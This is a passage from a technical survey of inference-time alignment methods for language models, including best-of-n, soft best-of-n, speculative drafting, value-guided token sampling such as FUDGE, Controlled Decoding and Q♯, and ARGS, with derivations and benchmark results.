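Whether that makes best-of-n a good approximation depends on whether the size of a score gap is meaningful. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, it is, because each gap estimates the log odds that one response is preferred to the other. A win rate then loses information, since it counts a narrow win over the reference the same as a wide one. Gui and colleagues argue that preference data determine only the order of the responses, so the average score is arbitrary. That is too strong if Bradley-Terry holds, but using only the order is an advantage if the reward model ranks responses well and its gaps are unreliable.

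Two further papers compare best-of-n with the reward-tilted target distribution. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) first shows that if a policy is no further from the reference in KL divergence than the target is, and its average reward is at most ε lower than the target's, then its KL divergence from the target is at most ε/β. This follows from the identity J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*) in the previous section. Best-of-4 has an average reward 0.19 below that of the target with β ≈ 1.16, so its KL divergence from that target is 0.16 nats.

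They then show that, with n = exp(Δ) for a KL limit of Δ, the average reward of best-of-n approaches the optimum as responses get longer. The result relies on two strong assumptions, which they acknowledge are simplifications: the generator draws each token independently, and the reward is a sum of separate token rewards. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) relaxes both by letting each token depend on a fixed number of earlier ones and letting the reward be a sum over neighbouring contexts. The divergence between best-of-n and the target, divided by response length, still tends to zero.

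These theorems are of limited use in explaining practice. The divergence per token can vanish while the total divergence keeps growing, and n has to grow exponentially with length. At a third of a nat per token, a 300-token answer needs n ≈ 10⁴³. The theorems also don't cover a reward model that scores the response as a whole, for example by whether its final answer is correct.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar also find exactly when the two distributions coincide for a single choice with continuous scores. The scores must have a ceiling b, and their distance below it must be exponentially distributed with mean β(n − 1). The share of reference responses scoring below any l ≤ b is then exp((l − b)/(β(n − 1))). Best-of-n raises this share to the power n − 1, which gives the tilting factor, exp((l − b)/β). There is no reason to expect real scores to follow this pattern exactly.

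### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n draws n candidates, as before, but then chooses among them at random, giving candidate i the probability

exp(r(yᵢ)/β) / Σⱼ exp(r(yⱼ)/β)

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. If the four summaries in the first section's example score 0.4, 1.9, −0.7 and 1.1, then at β = 1 the sampler returns them with probabilities 0.13, 0.57, 0.04 and 0.26. Soft best-of-n approaches best-of-n as β shrinks towards zero, and approaches choosing a candidate uniformly at random as β grows, which is the same as sampling from the reference policy.

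As n grows with β fixed, soft best-of-n converges to the reward-tilted distribution. The candidates are drawn from the reference policy, and the softmax reweights them by reward. Its denominator, divided by n, estimates Z more accurately as n grows. Ordinary best-of-n instead converges to the single highest-scoring response.

Verdun and colleagues bound the remaining error:

KL(π*‖soft best-of-n) ≤ log(1 + V/n)

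where V is the variance of exp(r/β) under the reference policy, divided by Z². For large n the bound halves whenever n doubles, and they prove that no faster rate is possible in general. V is 3.0 in the example at β = 1 and 14.8 at β = 0.5. It is the same quantity that made Z expensive to estimate from samples. Strong steering makes it enormous. For scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the worst-case bound is about 5,500/n nats.

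The following table compares the samplers on the three-response example. The last column gives the highest average reward that any policy could achieve at the same KL divergence.

| Sampler | A | B | C | Draws | KL (nats) | Average reward | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling, β = 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 8.4 on average | 0.68 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| Threshold of 1 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 3.3 on average | 1.20 | 1.33 | 2.01 |
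| Best-of-4 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 4 | 0.46 | 1.13 | 1.32 |
| Soft best-of-4, β = 1 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 4 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Soft best-of-4 is far from its target distribution because four draws rarely include C. But it achieves almost all the reward available at its own KL divergence, and it behaves like a sampler with β close to 2. A user who sets β = 1 with a small n therefore gets steering that is efficient but much weaker than requested. Verdun and colleagues plot a similar three-outcome example, in which ordinary best-of-n falls short of the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence until n reaches about 50, while soft best-of-n stays close to it at every n.

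The drawback is a second setting to tune. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with best-of-Poisson, which picks n at random before each best-of-n round. The paper also shows that the true reward can fall once n is too large.

### What n responses cost

Each candidate requires generating a full response and scoring it with the reward model. The KL divergence grows as log n, where n is the number of candidates, so each extra nat requires about 2.7 times as many candidates. If scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, going from 4 candidates to 50 takes 12.5 times as much compute and raises the expected gain from 1.03σ to 2.25σ. Going from 50 to 1,000 takes 20 times as much compute and raises the gain to 3.24σ.

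The candidates don't depend on one another, so a server with spare capacity can generate them at the same time, and the user waits little longer than the slowest one takes. The total computation is the same as when generating them one by one. Rejection sampling is harder to schedule because the number of draws varies between requests. A server can draw in batches, but it discards any draws in the batch that follow the first accepted response.

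### Abandoning weak candidates early

Speculative rejection, which Beirami and colleagues credit to Sun and others (2024), saves computation by abandoning candidates that seem unlikely to be chosen. The sampler starts many responses at once, scores the unfinished texts, drops those with low scores and continues the rest. It may repeat this several times before choosing the best finished response.

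Best-of-16 with 400-token responses generates 6,400 tokens. If the sampler keeps only the top four candidates after 100 tokens, it generates 16 × 100 + 4 × 300 = 2,800 tokens, or 56% fewer. If the eventual winner is always among those four, the output is identical to that of best-of-16. If the early scores are uninformative, the four are a random selection and the output is equivalent to best-of-4, which would take only 1,600 tokens. The value of dropping candidates early therefore depends on the early scores, which may be unreliable because an ordinary reward model is trained on complete responses. For example, a response that opens with a careful restatement of the problem may score badly at first and well at the end.

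### Drafting with a smaller model

Another economy is to let a small model write the candidates. Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, do this without giving up the large generator's target distribution. If π_S is the small draft model, then

π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) = π_S(y) exp(r̃(y)/β), where r̃(y) = r(y) + β log( π_ref(y) / π_S(y) )

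The adjusted reward r̃ lowers the score of text to which the draft model assigns a higher probability than the generator does, and raises the score when the generator's probability is higher. Soft best-of-n on the draft model's candidates, with r̃ in place of r, therefore converges to the generator's own reward-tilted distribution. This needs fewer passes through the generator, because writing 100 tokens takes 100 sequential passes, while computing the probability of 100 given tokens takes only one.

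The method works through a mathematical solution one reasoning step at a time, where a blank line ends each step:

1. The draft model writes n candidates for the next step.
2. A reward model that can score partial solutions scores each candidate, and the generator computes its probability.
3. The sampler picks one candidate with probability proportional to exp(r̃/β).
4. If the chosen candidate's r̃ is at least 0.5, the sampler adds it to the solution. Otherwise the generator writes n candidates of its own, and ordinary soft best-of-n chooses among them.

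In one problem from the tests, the draft model rounded 233/43 to 5.5 instead of 5.4186. The reward model scored this step 0.998 out of 1, but its adjusted reward was only 0.148. With β at 0.05, this difference means the generator assigned the step a probability about 24 million times lower than the draft model did. The sampler rejected the step, and the generator wrote the correct figure. The same adjustment sometimes rejects correct steps that the generator would have worded differently.

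Geuter and colleagues tested two pairs of Alibaba's Qwen models, Qwen2.5-Math with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 1.7 and 14 billion. They used three random seeds and up to 500 problems from each of five benchmarks (MATH500, OlympiadBench, Minerva Math, GSM8K and the science and mathematics part of MMLU). The table gives the average accuracy and the time per problem, which is the reported time per step multiplied by the reported number of steps.

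| Sampler | Qwen2.5-Math accuracy | Seconds | Qwen3 accuracy | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft model, soft best-of-4 | 55.5% | 3.1 | 56.6% | 9.4 |
| Guided Speculative Inference, n = 4 | 59.5% | 4.6 | 65.2% | 15.0 |
| Guided Speculative Inference, n = 16 | 60.0% | 8.2 | 66.9% | 33.3 |
| Generator, n = 1 | 58.2% | 3.6 | 67.5% | 13.7 |
| Generator, soft best-of-4 | 61.3% | 5.8 | 68.9% | 20.7 |
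| Generator, soft best-of-16 | 62.1% | 9.9 | 69.4% | 45.1 |

The reported latency saving of up to 28% matches the result for Qwen3 at n = 4, where time fell from 20.7 to 15.0 seconds and accuracy dropped by 3.7 points. Guided Speculative Inference clearly beats both soft best-of-n with the draft model and reward-guided speculative decoding, an earlier method that accepts draft steps on the reward alone. The earlier method reached 60.8% accuracy with Qwen3 at n = 4, and it rarely used the larger model because it accepted about 97% of draft steps. Guided Speculative Inference sometimes matched or passed the generator's own soft best-of-n on individual benchmarks, but its average was lower at every n. With Qwen2.5-Math, its time saving had disappeared by n = 64, and at n = 256 it was roughly 15% slower than using the generator throughout.

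Comparing samplers at the same n also favors the method, because a user who wants speed can ask the generator for fewer candidates. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a single candidate per step was faster and more accurate than Guided Speculative Inference with four. With Qwen2.5-Math, the generator with four candidates was faster and more accurate than the method with sixteen. Each model also ran on its own GPU, so drafting needed an extra one. Geuter and colleagues did not test ordinary speculative decoding, which uses a small model to speed up a large one without changing the large model's output distribution, because they expected it to scale badly to many parallel candidates.

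The convergence guarantee gives little support at these settings either. For scores up to 1, the number of candidates it requires grows as exp(2/β). In Geuter and colleagues' example with β = 1, 201 candidates bring the divergence from the target below 0.1 nats, but they advise against using the bound to choose settings. With the β of 0.05 from their experiments, the same formula gives about 7 × 10¹⁸ candidates per step.

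## Choosing each token with a learned value function

A sampler can also apply the reward during generation, by changing the probabilities of the next token. There is an exact rule for sampling from the reward-tilted distribution this way, but it requires the soft value of each prefix. Nobody can compute that value for real text, so a neural network has to estimate it. Researchers disagree about which value to estimate and how to train the network, and small errors in the estimates can make the samples much worse.

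### The exact next-token rule

Let s be a prefix and z a possible next token. Under any distribution over responses, the probability of z after s is the total probability of the responses that begin with s and z, divided by the total probability of those that begin with s. For the reward-tilted distribution, the responses that begin with s have a total probability of

π_ref(s) × E[exp(r/β) | s] / Z

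where π_ref(s) is the probability that the generator writes s, and the average runs over the generator's own completions of s. Dividing the expression for s plus z by the expression for s cancels Z:

π*(z | s) = π_ref(z | s) × E[exp(r/β) | s, z] / E[exp(r/β) | s]

The soft value of a prefix is V(s) = β log E[exp(r/β) | s], so the rule becomes

π*(z | s) = π_ref(z | s) exp(V(s, z)/β) / Σ π_ref(z′ | s) exp(V(s, z′)/β)

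with the sum over every token z′ in the vocabulary, rather than over every possible response as in Z. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, reach the same rule by working backwards from the last token, and credit it to papers from 2018 onwards.

At the empty prefix, V equals β log Z, the maximum of the objective J. More generally, V(s) is the highest value of average reward minus β times KL that any policy can achieve from s onwards. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the soft value therefore already includes the KL penalty for steering the later tokens.

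Sampling is efficient with exact soft values. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) compares rejection sampling over whole responses with rejection sampling one token at a time. If the target at most doubles the probability of each token, a response of H tokens can still be up to 2^H times as likely under the target as under the reference, so whole-response sampling can need 2^H draws. Token-by-token sampling needs about 2H. However, computing V(s) exactly is usually as intractable as computing Z.

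### Soft value against expected value

Many methods instead use the expected value, which is the plain average of r over the generator's completions. This is easier to learn, but it gives a different distribution.

Suppose β = 1 and there are two possible tokens, a and b, each with probability 0.5. Token a always leads to a reward of 1. Token b leads to a reward of 3 with probability 0.2 and otherwise to 0. The expected value is 1 for a and 0.6 for b. The soft value of a is also 1, because its reward never varies, while the soft value of b is log(0.2 × e³ + 0.8) = 1.57. The expected-value rule picks a with probability 0.60, and the exact rule picks it with probability 0.36.

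Computing the whole distribution confirms the second figure. The three possible responses have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 and rewards of 1, 3 and 0. Multiplying each probability by exp(r) and renormalising gives 0.36, 0.53 and 0.11.

The expected value of b is too low because it is the average reward when the unsteered generator writes the rest. Suppose one more token determines whether the ending is good or bad. The exact sampler steers that token too, which raises the chance of the good ending from 0.2 to 0.83. The average reward after b is then 2.50, and the KL penalty for the steering is 0.93 nats. Subtracting the penalty gives the soft value, 1.57.

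Overall, the exact rule gives an average reward of 1.96 at a distance of 0.63 nats from the reference policy. The expected-value rule, applied at both steps, gives 1.60 at 0.39 nats. A reward-tilted distribution at 0.39 nats (β ≈ 1.25) would give 1.69.

The soft value is never below the expected value. If the rewards of a prefix's completions follow a normal distribution with variance σ², the soft value is higher by σ²/(2β). Adding the same amount to every token's value doesn't change the probabilities after renormalisation, so the expected-value rule is exact when σ² is the same for every next token, and nearly exact when β is large. When β is small, the expected-value rule undervalues tokens that can lead to rare completions with very high reward.

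Zhou and colleagues prove that the expected-value rule can do much worse than the exact rule. In their example, going left always earns 0.1, while going right earns 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0. As β shrinks towards zero, the expected-value rule always goes left and earns 0.1, while the exact rule goes right and finds the path that earns 1.

They also claim that the exact rule has a KL advantage, with limits of log(1/p_L) for the expected-value rule and log(1/p_R) for the exact rule, where p_L and p_R are the reference probabilities of going left and right. The second limit counts only the first choice. Selecting the one path in twenty with reward 1 adds another log 20 ≈ 3 nats, so in this example the expected-value rule is further from the reference only if p_L is less than a twentieth of p_R.

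### FUDGE

For one type of reward, the exact rule is simply Bayes' rule for the next token. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, start from an attribute that the finished text should have, such as formality, and use

P(z | s, attribute) ∝ P(attribute | s, z) × P(z | s)

A small classifier estimates the first factor, and the generator supplies the second. The classifier reads an unfinished text and predicts whether the finished text will have the attribute. If the reward r is the log-probability of the attribute and β = 1, the average of exp(r/β) over completions is P(attribute | s, z). FUDGE is therefore exact for this reward if the classifier is accurate for the generator's own completions.

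Yang and Klein train the classifier on every prefix of each training text, giving each prefix the label of the finished text. During sampling, they score only the generator's 200 most likely next tokens.

The hardest test in the FUDGE paper, on GPT-2 Medium, was to complete a rhyming couplet after a line from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. The new line had to be in iambic pentameter, rhyme and end a sentence. FUDGE used a separate predictor for each requirement, trained on 10 million GPT-2 texts, and added their log-probabilities, which assumes that the requirements are roughly independent. The unsteered generator and the Plug and Play method never succeeded, while a fine-tuned model succeeded 21% of the time and FUDGE 44%. Shakespeare's own lines passed the automatic checker only 45% of the time, so the checker is a narrow test. Steering also lowered an automatic grammar score from 0.52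 to 0.44.

One completion had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. After seven syllables, FUDGE produced "pretty" before "clear", which made "clear" the tenth syllable instead of the eighth. A classifier that scored only the text so far would have had no basis for favouring "pretty".

### What Controlled Decoding optimises

Controlled Decoding, the method of Mudgal and colleagues, extends this approach to any reward with an upper limit. Write U(s) for the expected value of prefix s. At each prefix, the method chooses the next-token distribution π that maximises

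Σ π(z | s) U(s, z) − U(s) − β KL( π(· | s) ‖ π_ref(· | s) )

The first two terms are the expected gain in value from choosing the next token with π instead of the reference. The last term penalises the divergence at this token only. This is the KL-regularised objective again, with tokens in place of responses, so the optimum is π_ref(z | s) exp(U(s, z)/β), renormalised.

That would be right if the sampler steered only one token and left the generator to write the rest alone. But the sampler also steers every later token, and the objective at s ignores the extra reward and KL this produces. In the two-token example, picking a with probability 0.60 is optimal for the per-token objective but wrong for the reward-tilted distribution. Mudgal and colleagues note that their formulation is more restrictive than the sequence-level one, but they still measure reward and KL over whole responses. Their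 claim that the method provably samples from a solution to the reinforcement learning objective refers to the per-token objective.

Controlled Decoding also differs from FUDGE when it uses the same kind of reward as FUDGE. Suppose that half of a prefix's completions have a 0.9 chance of being judged harmless and the other half have a 0.01 chance. FUDGE multiplies the token's probability by the average of these chances, 0.455. Controlled Decoding at β = 1 averages their logarithms instead, which multiplies the token's probability by 0.095 and so penalises the risky token much more heavily.

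### Two ways to train the value model

The value model is a language model that outputs a number for each prefix. Mudgal and colleagues train it in two ways. The first, CD-FUDGE, samples a response from the generator, scores it, and moves the prediction at every prefix towards that final reward by minimising the squared error. A single reward is a noisy label. In the two-token example, the label for b is 3 one time in five and otherwise 0, but the prediction that minimises the average squared error is the mean, 0.6. Mudgal and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, training converges to the best fit to the expected values.

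CD-Q instead uses the fact that the expected value of a prefix is the average of the expected values one token later:

U(s) = Σ π_ref(z | s) U(s, z)

At the end token, U equals the reward. Training moves each prediction towards the right-hand side, computed with the network's current estimates. Once the network has learned the values of b's two endings, the target for b is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6 every time, with no sampling noise. The responses can come from any source, though training needs the generator's next-token probabilities. But the network learns partly from its own estimates, so an error at one prefix spreads to earlier ones.

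*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) criticises fitting every prefix to one observed reward, because a prefix's value should reflect all its possible completions. It proposes matching only an aggregate of the predictions along a response to the reward. A single reward is indeed a noisy target for a prefix's value, but the noise averages out over enough responses. Matching only the aggregate does not determine how the value is divided among the prefixes, and a token-by-token sampler depends on that division.

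Neither of Mudgal and colleagues' methods learns the soft value. One way to learn it is to fit exp(r/β) instead of r. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the training targets range from 1 to about 22,000, so a few high-scoring responses dominate the fit. Zhou and colleagues instead train a network to predict the distribution of rewards over the generator's completions. The sampler can then use that distribution to compute the soft value at any β. If an answer can only be right or wrong, the network only needs to predict the probability that it is right.

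### Sampling by tokens and by blocks

Tokenwise sampling adds U(s, z)/β to the generator's logit for each token and samples from the resulting distribution, so the value model must score every candidate token. It can output scores for the whole vocabulary at once, or it can take each candidate as a separate input, which requires more computation. In validation tests by Zhou and colleagues, using separate inputs was about one point more accurate on mathematics problems.

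In blockwise best-of-K, the generator writes K continuations of M tokens each. The sampler keeps the one with the highest value, and the process repeats until the response ends. The sampler can send each chosen block to the user immediately, whereas best-of-n has to finish all n responses before sending any text.

Mudgal and colleagues bound the KL divergence by applying the best-of-n formula to each block and adding the results. With K = 6 candidates per block, the bound is 0.96 nats for one block and 2.9 nats for three, the same as the formula gives for best-of-50. Like best-of-n, the method uses only the order of the values and doesn't sample from the reward-tilted distribution.

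### The PaLM 2 experiments

In experiments in 2023 and 2024, Mudgal and colleagues used PaLM 2-XXS, the smallest of Google's PaLM 2 models, as both the generator and the starting point for the value models. They compared the results with best-of-n and with three methods that change the generator's weights: PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm; DPO, Rafailov and colleagues' method of training directly on preference pairs; and IPO, a variant of DPO with extra regularisation.

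With response length as the reward, blockwise CD-Q at K = 6 gave about the same length and KL divergence as best-of-50. Tokenwise sampling with either value model had a better trade-off between length and KL divergence than DPO and IPO. Blockwise CD-FUDGE did clearly worse than blockwise CD-Q, and its value model's predictions of the length of finished responses were much noisier than CD-Q's.

In the helpfulness and harmlessness experiments, the reward model was trained on Anthropic's preference data, and a larger PaLM 2 model judged the responses. Tokenwise sampling barely improved on the baselines. Both blockwise versions improved the win rate substantially but fell short of best-of-n. On summaries, blockwise CD-Q beat IPO but also fell short of best-of-n.

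A check on 1,500 preference pairs helps explain the difference. On test data, the reward model scored the human-preferred response higher 71% of the time, and both value models did so 63% of the time. A perfectly trained value model would have matched the reward model, because the expected value of a finished response is just its reward. The value models' margin over guessing was more than a third smaller, even though scoring finished responses is easier than scoring prefixes. They were no more accurate on the training pairs, so overfitting isn't the cause. The researchers suspect noise in the training data. Best-of-n avoids the problem because it applies the reward model directly to finished text.

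Steering for helpfulness and harmlessness alone made responses longer. Adding a length penalty through a second value model kept the length unchanged but lowered the win rate. The researchers could change the mix of the two rewards without retraining. The two models' predictions can be added when they are expected values, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. This isn't true of soft values.

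A prefix's expected value depends on which generator completes it, so a value model trained for one generator is only approximate for another. Even so, the value models trained for PaLM 2-XXS worked on two larger PaLM 2 models, where blockwise CD-Q was on par with best-of-n for both length and helpfulness.

**Block size.** Smaller blocks generally gave a worse trade-off on helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers stopped at 32 tokens because longer blocks would eliminate the savings over best-of-n.

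**DPO plus steering.** Applying blockwise CD-Q to a generator already fine-tuned with DPO gave the best trade-off by a narrow margin. At a total of about 5 nats, half from DPO and half from steering, K = 8 on the DPO generator did as well as K = 32 on the original generator. But with K = 4, DPO plus blockwise CD-Q only matched DPO plus best-of-4. On length, blockwise CD-Q without DPO beat DPO plus best-of-K at equal K, and the lead grew with K.

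The method worked very well when the reward was easy to predict from a prefix. On human preferences, the value model offered little improvement over best-of-n, except that it produced output earlier and used fewer candidates.

### The soft value on mathematics problems

Zhou and colleagues tested the exact rule on Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama models, using a value model with 1 billion parameters. The test problems came from GSM8K, which contains school arithmetic, and MATH, which contains competition problems. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

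| Generator and test | Accuracy, unsteered | Accuracy, expected value | Accuracy, soft value | KL, expected value | KL, soft value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.8 | 8.69 |

The accuracy gains over the expected-value rule are small and may not come from the soft value at all, since the method also differs from Controlled Decoding in its loss function and in retraining on steered text. In the ablations, each of those changes added between 0.9 and 2.0 points.

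The reduction in KL is much larger, which follows from the formulas. At the default β of 0.1, the exact rule multiplies each token's probability by a factor almost exactly proportional to the token's chance of leading to a correct answer. This factor is 1.8 times as large for a token with a 90% chance as for one with a 50% chance, while under the expected-value rule it is exp(0.4/0.1) ≈ 55 times as large. As β shrinks further, the exact rule approaches the generator's distribution conditioned on a correct answer, while the ratio under the expected-value rule grows without limit. The researchers found that at small β, the expected-value rule drifted so far from the generator's distribution that its accuracy fell below that of the unsteered generator.

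On one synthetic task, the choice of value made no difference. The generator had to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given end point, but it had learned to pick the first step at random and follow that path to its end. Both rules corrected this almost completely, while REINFORCE (a basic reinforcement learning method) and DPO did not. The result makes sense because the first step determines the outcome, so the soft and expected values are equal from then on.

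A value model can also be far smaller than the generator. The 1-billion-parameter model raised the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on MATH from 60.6% to 63.1%, and a 3-billion-parameter one raised it to 64.1%. The gain for the older Llama 3 70B was about one percentage point.

### How small errors add up

A value model with only small errors at each prefix can still move the output far from the target distribution, because the errors accumulate over tokens. Rohatgi and colleagues consider a generator that draws each token from a, b and c with equal probability, and a target that excludes every response containing c. The correct sampler draws a and b equally often. Suppose the estimate of E[exp(r/β) | s] is 10% too high whenever the last token is a. The sampler then draws a 52.4% of the time. The divergence from the target is about 0.001 nats over one token, but 1.1 nats over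 1,000 tokens. The error must therefore shrink as responses get longer to keep the output close to the target.

In another of their examples, the estimate after each token is the true value from before that token was added. This estimate is always within a factor of two of the correct value, but it is the same for every possible next token, so it doesn't affect the choice and the sampler reproduces the reference policy.

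A tokenwise sampler relies on differences in value between prefixes that are identical except for their last token. These are often tiny compared with the differences between whole responses, so a value function fitted with squared error can be accurate overall without capturing them. This may partly explain why tokenwise sampling did so little for helpfulness. Blocks of 32 tokens differ more from one another and require fewer decisions. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that errors don't accumulate if the estimates are the exact values for some other reward, but ordinary training doesn't ensure this. Their own remedy lets the sampler go back and redraw earlier tokens.

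### Retraining on steered text

A value model trained on the generator's own responses also gives less reliable estimates once it steers generation, because steering moves the text towards prefixes that were rare in the training data.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, address this with iterative value refinement:

1. Sample four responses per prompt from the generator and score them with the reward model.
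2. Train the value model to predict the final reward from every prefix.
3. Sample new responses with the value model steering, score them, and train again.

Two rounds were usually enough. The tests used Llama models and a blockwise beam search, which keeps several candidate texts, extends each in several ways and retains the extensions with the highest values.

| Method | Reward, summaries | Reward, dialogue |
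|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | 4.05 | about 2.7 |
| VAS | 4.15 | about 2.7 |
| First round only | 4.25 | 2.8 |
| With refinement | 4.3 | 3.1 |

VAS, a 2024 method, trains its value network on targets that mix the observed reward with the network's own later estimates. The summariser scored 3.2 without steering. Refining the network on steered text made almost no difference to summaries, and sampling four responses per prompt helped them more. Refinement clearly helped in dialogue, though a third round brought the dialogue score only to 3.15.

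All these scores come from the reward model itself. In a separate evaluation with GPT-4 as the judge, the refined method's dialogue responses beat the unsteered model's 77.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% for DPO, 68.5% for VAS and 64.9% for FUDGE. Liu and colleagues estimate that the refined method took eight times as much training compute as VAS or FUDGE, and half as much as DPO.

The researchers also used the method against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On 200 test prompts, it raised the share of safe answers from 65% to 81% for a Llama model with its safety training removed. A value model trained on the unsafe model's own responses raised the share to 86%. The researchers suggest this was because its training data was more varied.

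Iterative value refinement has a theoretical flaw. From the second round on, the labels are rewards of responses the sampler steered to the end, so the value model learns the average reward under steering. In the two-token example, that average is 2.50 for b. Using it in the next-token rule lowers the probability of a to 0.18, half the correct 0.36, because this average includes the benefit of later steering but not its KL penalty. Rewards did improve in the tests, but the sampler's target is no longer the reward-tilted distribution for the chosen β.

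Zhou and colleagues avoid the flaw by steering up to a random point, letting the unsteered generator finish the response, and training only on the prefixes after the switch. The value model then trains on prefixes that steering produces, while the labels still come from the generator's own completions, as the definition of the soft value requires. A second round of training added about one point of validation accuracy on both mathematics sets, and further rounds brought no major improvement.

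### Spending more candidates on early blocks

Blockwise best-of-K draws the same number of candidates for every block. In *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) keep the block size fixed but vary the number of candidates. With twelve candidates to spread over four blocks, a uniform schedule draws 3, 3, 3 and 3, while a decaying one might draw 6, 3, 2 and 1. They argue that the opening often determines the rest of a response, so one that begins by refusing a harmful request rarely turns harmful later. They apply existing reward models to the unfinished text instead of training a value model.

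They tested eight models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on two harmlessness sets, positive film reviews and GSM8K. GPT-4.1 compared each steered response with an unsteered one. At what they describe as the same compute as best-of-30, the decaying schedule had the higher win rate in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and task. The smallest margin was under one point, and the largest was 24 points, for Mistral-7B on GSM8K (77% against 54%).

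The evidence for the decay itself is weaker, because much of the gain may come from choosing block by block, whatever the schedule. On DeepSeek-7B, the average reward-model scores for harmlessness were 0.23 for the decaying schedule, 0.20 for uniform and 0.22 for growing, so the growing schedule beat the uniform one. On film reviews, the decaying and uniform schedules tied at 0.99. The schedules differed more clearly in a beam-search version, where the harmlessness win rates with Llama 3.1 8B were 82% for decaying, 78% for uniform and 75% for growing. The order was the same for three other models.

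To explain the advantage, Quamar and colleagues measured how much the scores of candidate blocks vary. Over 50 prompts, the variance fell by 46% from the first block to the second and by more than 75% by the fourth, so an extra candidate helps more in early blocks. But this supports only a mild decay in the number of candidates per block. If scores were normally distributed and the gains from each block added up, a schedule of 4, 3, 3 and 2 candidates would slightly beat the uniform one, and 6, 3, 2 and 1 would do worse than uniform. A steep decay would help only if a good opening also improves later blocks, which the researchers believe but did not measure separately.

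## Scoring unfinished text

A reward model trained on complete responses doesn't reliably score a prefix. Its training data contains no prefixes, and its score comes from the internal state at the end token, which a prefix doesn't have. The network still returns a number for any text, and the token-level methods that need the least compute use that number in place of the soft value, the quantity that would make the next-token rule exact. Later methods train the scorer on prefixes or build it so that every token has its own reward.

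For example, suppose a user asks whether to clean a bathroom with a mixture of bleach and vinegar. The generator has written "Many people", and the next word is equally likely to be "mix" or "ask". "Mix" usually leads to "mix them, but the reaction releases chlorine gas, so keep them apart", while "ask" leads to a vague answer about which surfaces tolerate bleach. As a finished answer, "Many people mix" reads like encouragement. If the reward model gives it −1.5 and gives "Many people ask" 0.5, then at β = 1 the sampler picks "ask" 88% of the time, and the answer usually omits the warning.

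### Adding a prefix score to each logit

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, use an ordinary reward model in this way. At each step, the sampler takes the generator's k most likely next tokens, appends each one to the prefix s, and scores the k extended texts. Token z then gets the total

log π_ref(z | s) + w r(s, z)

where the weight w plays the part of 1/β. One version of ARGS samples from the softmax of these totals. The main version is greedy: it always takes the token with the highest total, so it returns the same response every time and doesn't sample from any target distribution.

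Khanov and colleagues tested the greedy version of ARGS on a LLaMA-7B model fine-tuned on the preferred responses in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. With w = 1.5 and k = 10, the average reward was 19.56% higher than for greedy decoding without steering. That percentage depends on the arbitrary zero point of the reward scale, and the same reward model both steered the decoding and scored the responses. GPT-4 compared responses to 300 prompts and rated ARGS at least as good as unsteered greedy decoding 64.3% of the time. The figure was 54.3% against ordinary top-k sampling, which is little evidence of improvement because ties count in favour of ARGS.

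As the weight w increased, the average reward rose and then fell, which points directly to the prefix problem. With exact soft values, stronger steering would always raise the reward model's own score, so disagreement between the reward model and human judgement can't explain the fall. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a large weight favours short-term reward.

ARGS remains a common baseline. For example, *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) uses the greedy version with k = 25 and weights of 0.5 or 1.

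### Storing the scorer's earlier work

Scoring k candidates at every step takes a lot of compute if the reward model has to read the whole text each time. With 20 candidates and a 200-token response, it would process about 402,000 tokens, not counting the prompt. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) reduces this to 4,000 by using a unidirectional reward model, in which the internal state at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. Appending a token leaves the earlier states unchanged, so the sampler can store them and compute only the new one. A bidirectional model has to recompute every state, because each depends on the whole text.

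The sampler adds a multiple of the score, which lies between 0 and 1, to the logits of the k most likely tokens and samples from the result. Unlike ARGS, the method trains its scorer on prefixes. Humans rated the training texts, and the loss is the squared error between the full text's rating and the scorer's prediction at each prefix. Longer prefixes get more weight, with the prediction after 20 tokens counting 20 times as much as the prediction after one. The scorer therefore learns roughly the average rating of training texts that begin with a given prefix. This resembles the expected value, but the average is over human-written texts instead of the generator's own completions.

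Deng and Raffel used the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 Small as the scorer and tested it on avoiding toxic text and controlling sentiment. With GPT-2 Large as the generator, their method had the lowest average maximum toxicity of the methods they compared, including those that retrain the generator. The continuations had at most 20 tokens, and toxicity often depends on a few words, so scoring prefixes in this test is easier than judging whether an unfinished argument will turn out well.

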